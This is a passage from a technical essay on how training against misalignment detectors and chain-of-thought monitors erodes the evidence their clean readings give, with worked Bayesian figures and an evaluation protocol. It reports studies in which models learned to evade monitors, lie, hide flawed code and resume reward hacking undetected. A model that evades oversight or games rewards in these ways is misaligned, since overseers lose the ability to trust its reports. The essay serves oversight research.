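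According to the reply, the closeness of the two neighbouring models determines very little by itself, because the outcome also depends on how much the rest of the loss favours one over the other. Suppose the penalty is worth 1 unit. If the rest of the loss favours the failing model by 10 units, the penalty is too small to matter. If it favours the passing model by 10 units, training would have produced a model that evades the test even without the penalty. The penalty changes the outcome only when the rest of the loss is nearly equal for the two models. Even then, training might also be able to reach an aligned model, and the balance early in training may differ from the balance at the end.

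A theorem in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) gives some support to the closeness assumption. It concerns black-box tests, which examine only a model's outputs. For any set of forbidden behaviours and any data used for a later update, there is a model that passes the test and then misbehaves after a single gradient step. A second theorem puts no upper limit on how much the model can misbehave after that step. A model that passes and one that misbehaves can therefore be one step apart, although that step can be long if the gradient is large. The theorems show that such models exist, but they don't show that ordinary training would find one, and they don't cover detectors that read activations.

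In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, training against a strong lie detector produced a mostly honest model, while training against a weak one produced a model that lied almost all the time. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* adds that the rate of lying also stayed below 25% when the researchers strongly penalized the model for drifting from its original, honest version. Honesty was easy to reach in that case because the model started out honest. MacDermott's 10% applies to runs that would mostly end in misalignment without the penalty, where staying close to the starting point might help much less.

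The same post describes an Anthropic experiment, *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, in which researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws into code. When they trained it against either a monitor that saw only the code or one that also saw the reasoning, the model learned to use its reasoning to evade the monitor. When they trained it against both at once, it could not use its reasoning to succeed more often without alerting the monitor that read the reasoning. A set of detectors may therefore be hard to evade even if each one is easy to evade alone, so MacDermott's assumption has to be checked for the whole set the developer trains on.

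### The base rate and the likelihood ratio under training

The reply to MacDermott covers both of his answers with a single formula:

posterior odds under a given training procedure = base-rate odds under that procedure × *a*/*b* under that procedure.

This is Bayes' rule with every quantity measured under the training the developer actually used. Discarding models that fail the test gives odds of alignment of 1/9 × 9, or a 50% chance, while training on an easily evaded test gives odds of 1/9 × 1, or a 10% chance. The most tempting mistake is to apply the likelihood ratio from before training to the trained model, which would give it a 50% chance of being aligned when MacDermott's assumptions imply 10%.

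The reply distinguishes three possible states of a detector after training. It is useless if every model passes, whether aligned or misaligned. It is still effective if misaligned models pass much less often than aligned ones, and worse than useless if misaligned models pass more often.

The reply also gives an example in which passing a test could become evidence against alignment. Suppose developers train a model to confess to very few mistakes. A mostly aligned model that still makes small mistakes may pass less often than a misaligned model that never admits anything. If 70% of aligned models and 95% of misaligned models pass, a pass provides −0.44 bits of evidence for alignment and lowers its probability from 10% to 7.6%, while a failure raises it from 10% to 40%. A developer who kept discarding models that failed would be discarding the ones more likely to be aligned, and would do better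 to accept the first model trained.

The table compares these states. All the figures are illustrative.

| Effect of training | Base rate | *a* | *b* | Bits in a pass | Probability of alignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the detector | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 | 50% |
| Every model learns to pass | 10% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| Misaligned models pass more often | 10% | 0.7 | 0.95 | −0.44 | 7.6% |
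| More models are aligned, few of the rest evade | 30% | 0.95 | 0.2 | 2.25 | 67% |
| Most models are aligned, all the rest evade | 60% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |

In the last row, training on the detector has raised the base rate of alignment from 10% to 60% and made the detector useless. The odds of alignment before any reading have risen from 1:9 to 3:2, a gain of 3.75 bits, but a pass has lost all 3.17 bits it used to provide. The net gain is 0.58 bits, so a model that passes after this training has a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% for one that passes without it. The pass contributes nothing to that 60%, because every model produced by this training passes.

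The 60% figure therefore needs other evidence to support it. The share of models that pass rose from 18% before the developer trained on the detector to 100% afterward, but that rise is just as compatible with a base rate that stayed at 10%. Someone who believes the base rate is 10% and someone who believes it is 60% would both expect a pass, so seeing one gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

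A detector that the developer kept out of training and selection could distinguish between the two views. If it still has *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1 on models from the new training, 58% of them should pass it at a base rate of 60%, and 18% at a base rate of 10%. In ten separate training runs, that would mean about six passes or about two. If a share *s* of the models pass, the estimated base rate is (*s* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). For any one model, a pass on this detector would raise the probability that it is aligned from 60% to 93%, or from 10% to 50%. Both results hold only if training against the first detector has not raised the held-out detector's miss rate. Where the misalignment is known, as in a model organism, researchers can instead count how often training removes it.

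Whether training on a detector is worthwhile also depends on what the developer gives up. If the developer could instead keep retraining until a model passes, and expects training on the detector to make it useless, then training on it is worthwhile only if it raises the base rate of aligned models above the probability of alignment that a pass would otherwise have given. That threshold is 50% in MacDermott's main example and only 2% in his pessimistic one, so a developer with a weak detector has much less to lose by training on it. But Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that training on a weak detector is also the most likely to produce evasion, in which case the base rate may not reach even 2%.

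The main argument that training can raise the base rate is that a model's values may form early and persist, while its ability to fool a test may grow throughout training. If so, applying the test to a weak model could steer it towards good values before it is able to fake them. By the end of training every model would pass, so passing would no longer be evidence of alignment, but more of the models would be aligned. The reply gives a deliberately crude illustration in which a developer asks a weak model whether it is aligned, restarts until it gives the right answer, and then trains it further in a way that makes learning easier for honest models than for dishonest ones. If values are less persistent than this assumes, or if models learn to fake the answer earlier, the same procedure would make the test uninformative without making more models aligned.

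OpenAI says in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributes this to changes ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading of responses during reinforcement learning. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that a model can behave better in alignment evaluations while becoming harder to monitor through its chain of thought. In the formula, that would be a higher base rate of alignment and a lower likelihood ratio for one of the detectors. Better evaluation results support the higher base rate only if the evaluations have not become easier for a misaligned model to pass.

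The same difficulty arises with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, its alignment results were similar to those of GPT-6 Astra, but it showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated and was better able to evade chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz takes similar scores to mean that developers are losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. If the miss rate has risen, an unchanged score is weaker evidence of alignment than before.

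None of this shows that OpenAI trained on those particular tests. The reply to MacDermott gives several reasons why a miss rate can rise without direct training. A more capable model may be able to pass a test that it could not have faked earlier. Text from the internet may contain examples of the same test, and other parts of the loss may reward something very similar. An evaluator who reuses the old value of *b* because nobody trained on the detector could still overestimate how much a pass is worth.

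### Alarms keep more of their value than clean readings

Suppose that after training, the detector still flags 1% of aligned models and 5% of misaligned ones. Then *a* is 0.99 and *b* is 0.95, and a clean reading is worth log₂(0.99/0.95), or 0.06 bits. An alarm is five times as likely from a misaligned model as from an aligned one, so it provides log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, of evidence of misalignment. Before training, a clean reading and an alarm were each worth 3.17 bits, so the clean reading has lost about 98% of its value, while the alarm has lost just over a quarter.

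| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned models that raise an alarm | 10% | 1% |
| Misaligned models that raise an alarm | 90% | 5% |
| Evidence of alignment in a clean reading | 3.17 bits | 0.06 bits |
| Evidence of misalignment in an alarm | 3.17 bits | 2.3 bits |

The difference arises because an alarm's value depends on the ratio of the two alarm rates, whereas a clean reading's value, when both rates are small, is roughly 1.44 bits times the gap between them. The gap here is only 0.04, so a clean reading is worth about 0.06 bits. Even with no false alarms, it would be worth only log₂(1/0.95), or 0.07 bits.

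For a model with a 60% chance of being aligned, a clean reading from this detector raises the probability to 61%, and an alarm lowers it to 23%. An alarm should therefore affect the decision about release, but only 2.6% of models produced by this training would raise one, and the detector would miss 95% of the misaligned models. It is still worth running, provided that nobody treats a clean reading as reassurance.

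The value of a clean reading also depends on how the developer responded to earlier alarms. Discarding the flagged model and starting again need not change the alarm rates for later models, but continuing to train the same model until the alarm stops makes the next clean reading even weaker evidence. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is more favourable to training away careless work and reward hacking than scheming, and says developers who catch a model scheming should probably not deploy it.

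An alarm can also become weaker evidence if a team searches for one. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* warns that enough optimization pressure might make any model look misaligned. Suppose a team runs 100 independent tests, each with an alarm rate of 1% for an aligned model and 5% for a misaligned one, and announces only that at least one test raised an alarm. This would happen 63% of the time with an aligned model and 99% of the time with a misaligned one, so the announcement provides 0.65 bits of evidence for misalignment, compared with 2.3 bits for an alarm from a single test. If the team instead reports that exactly one of the 100 tests raised an alarm, that is 3.6 bits of evidence for alignment, because a misaligned model would set off about five. Tests on a single model are seldom independent, so the true figures would be less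 extreme, but the team needs to report the number of tests for the same reason that a developer needs to report the number of discarded models.

Low alarm rates are also hard to measure. An evaluator who ran this detector on 20 misaligned test models would expect one alarm, but would see none 36% of the time. With no alarms, the evaluator could not tell whether the detector's alarms are still worth 2.3 bits or whether it no longer responds to misalignment.

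## Recording the pressure and estimating it in bits

A clean reading does not show how much pressure the detector's results put on the model, so the developers have to record that pressure as they work. Each time a detector result changes something about the model, they need to record enough detail to estimate the pressure in bits.

### Routes from the detector to the model

The most direct way to optimize a model against a monitor is to add a penalty to the reward or the loss. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) also describes indirect ways. Developers select on a monitor's results when they fix problems it uncovered, use its findings to choose a training method or architecture, or suppress outputs it flagged. These practices favour the kinds of misalignment that the monitor misses, even if its score never enters a reward.

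The same thing happens with an ordinary holdout set, which is data that analysts reserve for checking a finished model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that analysts rarely use a holdout set only once. They tune settings on it, check it to decide when to stop training, and look at its results before choosing what to try next.

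| Route | How the results reach the model | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Reward or loss | A flag lowers the reward or raises the loss | Responses scored, and the weight in force at each step |
| Data filtering | Developers drop flagged responses from the training data | Responses scored, and the share dropped |
| Checkpoints and hyperparameters | Developers compare saved versions or training settings and keep the one with the fewest flags | Every version compared, including the discarded ones |
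| Stopping rule | Training continues until the alarms stop | The number and timing of the checks |
| Repair after a failed test | Developers change the data, reward or architecture and train again | What they learned from the failure, and how far back they restarted |
| Queries during the work | A developer or an AI agent runs the detector before submitting anything | The number of queries, and how detailed the answers were |

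Repairs are the hardest to express in bits, because a team that reads the flagged transcripts may learn thousands of bits about what the detector responds to, rather than just the one bit that the model failed.

A detector can also lose evidence even when none of its results reach the model. Schulz describes "feedback spillover", in which pressure on a model's final answers also changes its reasoning, because the two share content and the same weights produce both. Penalizing talk of cheating in the answers can remove it from the reasoning while the cheating continues. The number of monitor results that reached the model would then be zero, so the record should also list any other reward that targets the same content.

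### Keeping a fraction of the candidates

The simplest estimate applies when developers generate candidates and keep those that pass the detector. If a fraction *p* pass, the developers have applied log₂(1/*p*) bits of selection, so keeping half the candidates applies one bit. In MacDermott's example, 18% of models pass, so accepting the first one that passes applies 2.47 bits.

The formula is a special case of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The divergence is the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that taking the first sample that falls in some subset produces a divergence equal to the negative logarithm of the subset's original probability.

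Bits of selection measure how far the choice of model has narrowed, and they don't reduce the evidence bit for bit. In MacDermott's example, a pass still provides 3.17 bits of evidence after 2.47 bits of selection, because discarding failed models doesn't change the miss rate. But the developer can't count the same pass twice, once for choosing the model and again for judging it.

Of the 2.47 bits, 0.74 go to raising the share of aligned models from 10% to 50%, 0.08 to selecting the aligned models that pass, and 1.66 to selecting the misaligned models that pass. Yudkowsky did not estimate how such pressure divides between alignment and evasion. For simple rejection with this detector, about two thirds of it goes to selecting misaligned models that pass. That share would be 18% if the miss rate were 1% instead of 10%.

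Keeping a fraction *p* of the candidates can make any one kind of model at most 1/*p* times as common as before. Misaligned models that pass the detector reach that limit because all of them survive. They rise from 9% of the candidates to 50% of the survivors, a factor of 5.6.

### Taking the best of *n*

Developers who have a score, and not just a pass or a fail, may take the best of *n* candidates. The usual formula for the divergence is

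ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). For *n* = 16 this gives 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits. Naming one candidate out of 16 takes 4 bits, which is the maximum. The divergence is smaller because the best of 16 random candidates does not always come from the top sixteenth of the distribution. Sometimes all 16 are mediocre.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats the formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. The formula is nearly exact when every possible outcome is so improbable that the *n* samples are unlikely to include a repeat. The paper's counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. The divergence in that case never exceeds one bit, however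 many samples the developer draws, while the formula's value grows without limit.

A pass/fail detector resembles the counterexample. The last column below gives the divergence for MacDermott's detector, assuming the developer picks at random among the candidates that pass, or among all the candidates if none pass.

| *n* | Formula (upper bound), bits | Maximum, log₂ *n* | Pass/fail detector, 18% pass |
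|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 2 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 2.65 | 4 | 2.13 |
| 64 | 4.58 | 6 | 2.47 |
| 1,000 | 8.52 | 9.97 | 2.47 |

With a pass/fail detector, the pressure levels off at log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the chance that a candidate passes, because developers can't use the results to choose among passing models. If they rank candidates by raw score instead, the pressure keeps growing with the number of candidates, *n*. The record should therefore include whether developers saw scores or only pass/fail results.

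### Estimates for gradient training

Gradient training does not draw candidates from a pool, so there is no *p* or *n* to count. One substitute is the divergence between the trained model's responses and those of a reference model, usually the model before training. Many developers already compute this divergence because they penalize it to keep the model close to its starting point.

This divergence includes everything that training changed, and most of that may have nothing to do with the detector. A more informative reference would be a model trained the same way but without the detector's results. It also makes no sense to add the divergence to the selection bits above, because the divergence describes one model's responses and the selection bits describe a choice among models.

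Divergence is also a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Gao and colleagues optimized GPT-3 models against a learned reward, once by reinforcement learning and once by taking the best of *n* responses. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence for the same improvement. They warn against the comparison because some changes to a model add divergence without affecting the reward, while a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. In OpenAI's early work on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Taking the best of *n* would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence.

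Gao and colleagues found that the two methods looked more alike when optimization was measured by the rise in the optimized score. For a detector, that means recording the pass rate before and after training. The two rates also give a minimum for the pressure. If the share of models that pass rises from 18% to 100%, the distribution of models has moved by at least 2.47 bits, and possibly much more, whatever the method.

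The other substitute is to count the results that the developers fed back. A pass/fail result carries at most one bit, and a whole-number grade from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7 bits. A training run that scores 100,000 responses as pass or fail could therefore transmit up to 100,000 bits, which is too high a limit to be useful. When the count is small, it guarantees that the results transmitted only a few bits.

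### How far leaked results can raise a miss rate

Suppose an evaluator draws 200 test prompts at random from a large pool. The developers see some results from these prompts, change the model and test it again on the same prompts. Dwork and colleagues prove a limit on how much the earlier results can help a misaligned model pass.

If the developers have received *k* bits of results, they could have seen at most 2ᵏ different sequences of results, each leading them to a particular model. Suppose a fresh random draw of prompts would miss any given misaligned model among these with probability at most β. Then the chance that the actual draw misses a misaligned model that its own results led to is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is no more than 2ᵏ × β. This bound holds however the developers used the results, even if they were trying to defeat the test.

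If the miss rate starts at 2⁻¹⁰ (about one in 1,000), six leaked bits can raise it to at most 2⁻⁴ (one in 16). If aligned models almost always pass, a pass gave 10 bits of evidence before the leak and gives at least 4 afterwards. In the worst case, each leaked bit cancels one bit of evidence. If the miss rate starts at 0.1, the limit rises to 0.2 after one pass/fail report, 0.4 after two and 0.8 after three. After a fourth it is 1.6, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

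The number of leaked bits can be smaller than the number of tests. If developers stop at the first pass and make at most 15 attempts, only 16 sequences of results are possible (a pass on one of the 15 attempts, or none), which is 4 bits instead of 15.

*A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (Esposito, Gastpar and Issa, 2019) gives a sharper version for reports that are partly random. Each possible report has a highest probability across all draws of the test, and the leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of these highest probabilities. If the evaluator reverses a quarter of all pass/fail reports at random, "pass" and "fail" each have a highest probability of 0.75. The sum is 1.5, so each report leaks at most about 0.58 bits. The total leakage from successive reports is at most the sum of their individual leakages, and later processing cannot increase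 it, so a team does not raise *k* by analysing old results more cleverly or passing them to colleagues.

The *k* in this bound has to be a maximum. Dwork and colleagues show that an average measure of information gives much weaker protection. With an original miss rate of 2⁻¹⁰, an average of six bits allows a miss rate as high as 30%, compared with 6% if six bits is the maximum. The 2.65 bits for the best of 16 is a divergence, which is also an average, so an evaluator can't use it as *k*. If the developers fixed the 16 candidates before the test and learned only which one scored best, *k* is 4 bits.

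### What the bound does not cover

When the limit exceeds 1, the theorem no longer guarantees anything, but the clean reading may still be evidence. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) gives an example in which the error from reusing a test set is known. The labels are pure noise, so every prediction rule is right 50% of the time. An analyst measures how well each of many features predicts the labels on the test set, combines the features that did better than 50% into a majority vote, and tests the combined rule on the same data. The rule appears to be 55% accurate if the number of features tested is a tenth of the number of cases, and 67% accurate if the two numbers are equal.

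With 1,000 cases and 100 questions, the answers leading up to the final test could carry nearly 1,000 bits, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Yet the final reading is wrong by only five points, and an evaluator who required 70% accuracy would still have rejected the rule. Smith also describes the opposite extreme, in which a single answer with enough decimal places could encode the entire test set, and a rule that memorized the set would get a perfect score. The bound is equally uninformative in both cases, so only a measurement can show how much evidence is left.

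The theorem also covers only errors that come from which prompts happen to be drawn. It requires a low β for every misaligned model that the results could lead to, and a miss rate averaged over models doesn't establish that. Suppose 10% of misaligned models pass on every possible set of prompts and the other 90% fail on every set. The average miss rate is 0.1, the same as in MacDermott's example. But β is 1 for the first group, so the theorem guarantees nothing about those models even if no results have leaked, and drawing new prompts will not help.

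The same goes for a detector with a random element, such as a probe that the evaluator fits to a random sample of labelled examples. Keeping the sample secret protects against a model that one particular probe happens to miss, but not against a model that every such probe would miss.

### Tests that survive reuse

The simplest way to prevent leaks is to use fresh prompts for every round. Smith points out that an evaluator with 1,000 prompts and ten rounds then has only 100 prompts for each. Dwork and colleagues designed methods that let an analyst reuse the same holdout set many times by limiting what the analyst learns from it. With one of them, Thresholdout, the analyst first measures a result on the training data. If the result on the holdout set is about the same, the analyst learns only that the two agree. Otherwise the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added.

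In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) developed a related method for machine learning competitions, whose organizers often just round scores or limit the number of submissions. Their algorithm reports a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the whole exchange can then be described by a short list of which submissions set a new best and what they scored. With 100 submissions, at most three new bests and ten possible scores, that list takes about 27 bits, whereas reporting a score for every submission could leak 332 bits.

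Even a 27-bit leak would make a miss rate of one in 1,000 uninformative, but a large enough test can still give a useful guarantee. Esposito and colleagues prove a bound that shows how large the test has to be. Suppose an evaluator wants to measure a model's alarm rate to within five percentage points. With 1,000 independent prompts, the probability of a larger error is at most 2⁻⁶·², and six leaked bits raise that limit to about 0.87, which guarantees almost nothing. With 10,000 prompts, the probability is at most 2⁻⁷¹, and still at most 2⁻⁴⁴ after a 27-bit leak. The number of bits a test can leak while keeping a useful guarantee grows in proportion to the number of prompts, as long as the prompts are independent. These methods control only sampling error, so none of them would remove a blind spot that every draw shares.

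### The winner's curse

Choosing the best of several noisy readings exaggerates how good the winner is, even if no model has learned anything about the detector. The candidate with the best reading is likely to be one whose measurement error happened to be favourable. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, give a bound for this effect. If the errors have mean zero and a typical size *s* (more precisely, if they are no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*), the best of *K* readings overstates the winner's true value by at most

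*s* × √(2 ln *K*)

on average. Tian and colleagues used it to check improvements to the code and prompts that surround an AI agent. With a standard deviation of 0.023 per reading and 10 to 30 candidates, the overstatement could reach 0.05 to 0.06, which was more than the smallest difference they were willing to treat as real. They averaged four runs for each reading, which halved the bound, and took a fresh measurement after accepting each change.

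Suppose a developer compares 16 checkpoints that all have a true alarm rate of 10%, using 200 independent responses from each. Each reading has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, so on average the lowest of the 16 could understate the true rate by as much as 5 points. The developer might report an alarm rate of about 5% for a checkpoint that is no better than the others. Testing the chosen checkpoint on 200 new responses would remove this bias.

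A fresh measurement corrects only for measurement noise. If training has taught a model to evade the detector, the detector will rate the model's new responses as clean as the old ones. Tian and colleagues similarly used 72 tasks that had played no part in their decisions to test whether the improvements carried over to new tasks.

### Why equal bits do unequal damage

Suppose two developers each pick the cleanest of 16 candidate models, and a misaligned model that evades the detector always scores better than any other kind. If each of the first developer's candidates has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being such a model, that developer picks one of these models 1.6% of the time. If the chance is 1 in 20 for the second developer's candidates, the figure is 56%. Both developers applied the same number of bits of selection, but their risks differ because evasion was more common among the second developer's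 candidates, and how common it was can't be calculated from the number of bits.

The distribution of the detector's errors also matters. A score can be thought of as the true quality plus an error. If very large errors are rare enough, the highest scores go mostly to good candidates, but if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are more common, they go mostly to candidates with a huge error in their favour. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes work finding that, as selection becomes stronger, optimization remains useful if the true quality has the heavier tail. As the error's tail becomes heavier by comparison, further optimization first becomes useless and then harmful.

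Limiting the divergence may not prevent this. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* shows that when the error is heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high score under a KL penalty with no gain in true quality over the starting model. When the error is light-tailed and independent of the true quality, the same penalty allows a real gain. A detector that reports only pass or fail should be less exposed to this problem, since an extremely clean score gets no more reward than one just below the threshold.

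Gao and colleagues' experiments show how the relation between pressure and damage varies in practice. They treated one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized against an imitation, the true reward rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls this the closest empirical forerunner of its own attempt to find such laws. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, and α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to the data, the true reward was close to

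*d*(α − β*d*) for the best of *n*, and *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Under the first formula, the gain in true reward falls to zero at four times the divergence at which true reward peaks. Under the second, it falls to zero at about 7.4 times that divergence. The position of the peak also depended on the size of the imitation model, so the same number of bits can leave one model short of its peak and carry another well past it. These were reward models for general helpfulness, judged against an artificial standard of truth, so we can't infer anything about misalignment detectors from the constants. But there was no fixed relation between bits and damage even in this controlled setting, so an evaluator should not assume one for a detector.

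### Nominal weights and applied pressure

Developers who put a detector in the reward usually describe the pressure by the detector's weight, for example 0.1. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) shows that this number can be misleading. The AI agent in the study designs machine-learning pipelines and explains its choices, for instance by claiming that a certain feature of the data is important. A verifier tests each claim by changing the pipeline to contradict it, rerunning the pipeline and checking whether performance drops. The agent's search then maximizes accuracy plus a weighted verifier score.

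Lee and colleagues define a pressure ratio, ρ, as the average actual contribution of the verifier's score to the objective, divided by the standard deviation of the accuracy scores over the run. In their original set-up, the nominal weight was 0.1, but ρ was only between 0.007 and 0.089 on the six datasets, partly because a rule adjusted the verifier's weight according to a pipeline's accuracy. On a dataset of credit applications, this rule cut the average weight to 34% of its set value. They had not introduced the rule to weaken the verifier, and they consider the verifier's robustness untested in that set-up because the agent had almost no incentive to exploit it.

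The verifier could influence the result even when the ratio was low, because the system used the verifier's score to choose among pipelines that were about equally accurate. This tie-break changed the final choice in 5 of 18 runs. It lies outside the objective, so ρ does not include it, and a developer who recorded only the reward would have missed it.

Lee and colleagues therefore also report how often the verifier changes the final selection. With the accuracy rule switched off, it did so in 33% of runs at a weight of 0.12 and 78% at a weight of 5. Raising the weight to 20 did not increase the share further (72%). They note that ρ can be inflated on tasks where accuracy hardly varies, and that it cannot distinguish a short burst of pressure from steady, weak pressure. Another weakness is that a verifier that gave every pipeline the same high score would produce a large ρ without steering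 the search at all. For a detector penalty, it would therefore make more sense to compare the variation in the penalty with the variation in the rest of the reward.

The agent could also exert pressure by querying the verifier. In one comparison, Lee and colleagues let the agent check claims up to four times per round before submitting a pipeline. On the credit data, the share of tested claims that passed rose from 40% to 50%, while the verifier's score on data kept out of the search fell by about half. Some of that fall may be an artefact of how the verifier scores small pipelines. The study used one verifier and one language model on tasks unrelated to misalignment, so it is better evidence about how to measure pressure than about how much a misalignment detector can withstand.

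A measure of pressure would be most useful if developers could compare it with the amount that makes a model evade the detector. Schulz cites experiments in which enough reinforcement learning against a monitor led to complete evasion. He asks how much pressure that takes and whether a given model was under a comparable amount during training, and he considers a rigorous comparison an open problem. Until someone solves it, developers can learn what a particular amount of pressure does to a detector only by applying the same training to models whose misalignment is already known.

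## Measuring the loss on models trained with and without pressure

To measure how much pressure weakens the evidence from a clean reading, an evaluator can train copies of the same models with and without the detector's signal and compare how often each group passes. The models must include both aligned and misaligned ones, because training can change *a* as well as *b*.

### The experiment step by step

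The evaluator starts with a set of misaligned model organisms and a matching set of benign models. One copy of each model goes through the developer's ordinary training without the detector. Another goes through the same training, on the same data and for the same number of steps, but with the detector's results used wherever they were used in training the real model. Settings such as the detector's weight, the number of responses it scored and the strength of any penalty for drifting from the starting model come from the developer's record of the pressure.

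When training ends, the evaluator relabels every model by its behaviour, and only then runs the detector on all of them with the same questions and threshold. The pass rates give *a*, *b* and the bits in a clean reading for each arm. Retained evidence is the bits for the arm trained with the detector's signal divided by the bits for the arm trained without it.

The models need new labels after training because a detector may pass a model whose flaw has been removed. Suppose 20 lying models are trained against the detector, and it then flags 6 of them. If all 20 still lie, the miss rate is 14/20, or 0.7. But if 10 have become honest and pass, only 4 of the 10 remaining liars pass, and the miss rate is 0.4. With *a* at 0.9, a clean reading would then be worth 1.17 bits, but an evaluator using the old labels would calculate 0.36. Benign models need new labels too, since training can teach an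 honest model to lie. The evaluator should also report how many models' labels changed, because that shows how the training affects the base rate.

The new labels should be based on what each model does, judged by something independent of the detector, such as hidden tests, rather than on what the model was told to do. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes identified prompts that called for deception almost perfectly (AUROC between 0.998 and 1.000), whether or not the model's answer was deceptive. An evaluator who labelled answers by their prompts would credit such a probe with catching lies that the model never told. If the flaw is a hidden belief, relabelling has the same ground-truth problem as the baseline.

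### An invented example

Suppose that each arm has 20 misaligned and 20 aligned models after relabelling, and that the detector gives these results:

| | Trained without the detector's signal | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models flagged | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Aligned models flagged | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| *a* | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| *b* | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 9 | 1.29 |
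| Bits in a pass | 3.17 | 0.36 |
| Probability of alignment after a pass, from a base rate of 10% | 50% | 12.5% |

In models trained with pressure, a clean reading retains 0.36 of its 3.17 bits of evidence against misalignment, or about 11%. An alarm retains more, with its evidence for misalignment falling from 3.17 bits to 1.58.

With these numbers, the evaluator can be confident that there was a loss. If the detector's signal had no effect on the miss rate, a gap this wide would occur in fewer than one experiment in 1,000. The size of the loss is much less certain. A rough 95% interval for the retained share runs from about zero to 40%.

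Even that interval assumes that the 20 misaligned models are independent. If they were all trained with the same recipe and differ only in random seed, and the recipe largely determines whether a model learns to evade the detector, they amount to little more than one observation. Twenty models with different flaws, implanted in different ways, would be far more informative.

### Evasion and ordinary drift

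A detector can get worse because ordinary training has changed the model. A probe fitted to one set of activations may be less accurate on those of a model that has since learned to write better code, even if nothing in the training rewarded evasion. The comparison model, trained without the detector, controls for this drift. But adding a penalty also makes the reward noisier and reduces the relative weight of its other parts, which could affect the detector's accuracy whatever the penalty is based on.

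A third arm would control for this. The evaluator trains another copy of each model with the detector's scores shuffled among the responses, so the penalties are as large and frequent as before but unrelated to what the detector found. Suppose the detector flags 14 of the 20 misaligned models from this arm and again 2 of the 20 aligned ones. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 0.9/0.3, or 3, which is 1.6 bits. Of the 2.8 bits lost in the example, 1.6 would be due to drift and 1.2 to what the models learned from the detector's results.

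A passing result is worth 2.8 bits less, however the loss is divided. The split matters to a developer deciding what to change, because removing the detector from the reward would recover the 1.2 bits and any part of the drift that came from the noise. The control is imperfect, since random penalties tend to cancel out and may move a model less than consistent ones. The evaluator should therefore check that the models in the two arms moved about equally far from their starting points.

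Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, show how large the drift can be. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on coding, mathematics and translating theorems into a formal language. Each task had a loophole that let a model earn the reward without doing the work. In one version of the training, the reward depended only on the task. In the other, the model also earned more when a chain-of-thought monitor judged that it was not cheating. A separate check determined whether the model had cheated.

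In mathematics and formal translation, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when the monitor wasn't part of the reward. When it was, accuracy fell further, and it fell in coding as well. The coding model cheated less for about the first 400 steps, then resumed cheating without the monitor detecting it. An evaluator who compared the models only before and after training against the monitor would have attributed the whole loss to pressure. None of the study's four reward schemes used shuffled scores, so the study can't show how much of the further loss came from adding a second reward of any kind.

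The study reports accuracy, which can fall while the evidence in a clean reading stays the same. Suppose a monitor passes 90% of honest solutions and 40% of hacks. Its accuracy is 87% if a tenth of the solutions are hacks and 63% if nine tenths are, but a clean reading gives 1.17 bits of evidence that a solution is honest in both cases. A growing share of hacks could therefore explain part of the drop in accuracy under the task reward alone, where cheating spread fastest. It is a poor explanation for the further drop when the monitor was in the reward, because those models took up cheating more slowly.

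Anwar and colleagues also had another model rate the reasoning from 0 to 4 for how completely it accounted for the answer. Putting the monitor in the reward raised this score from 0.81 to 1.67 in coding and from 2.13 to 3.27 in mathematics, even though the monitor became less accurate. Anyone who used the rating in place of the miss rate would have concluded that the pressure had helped.

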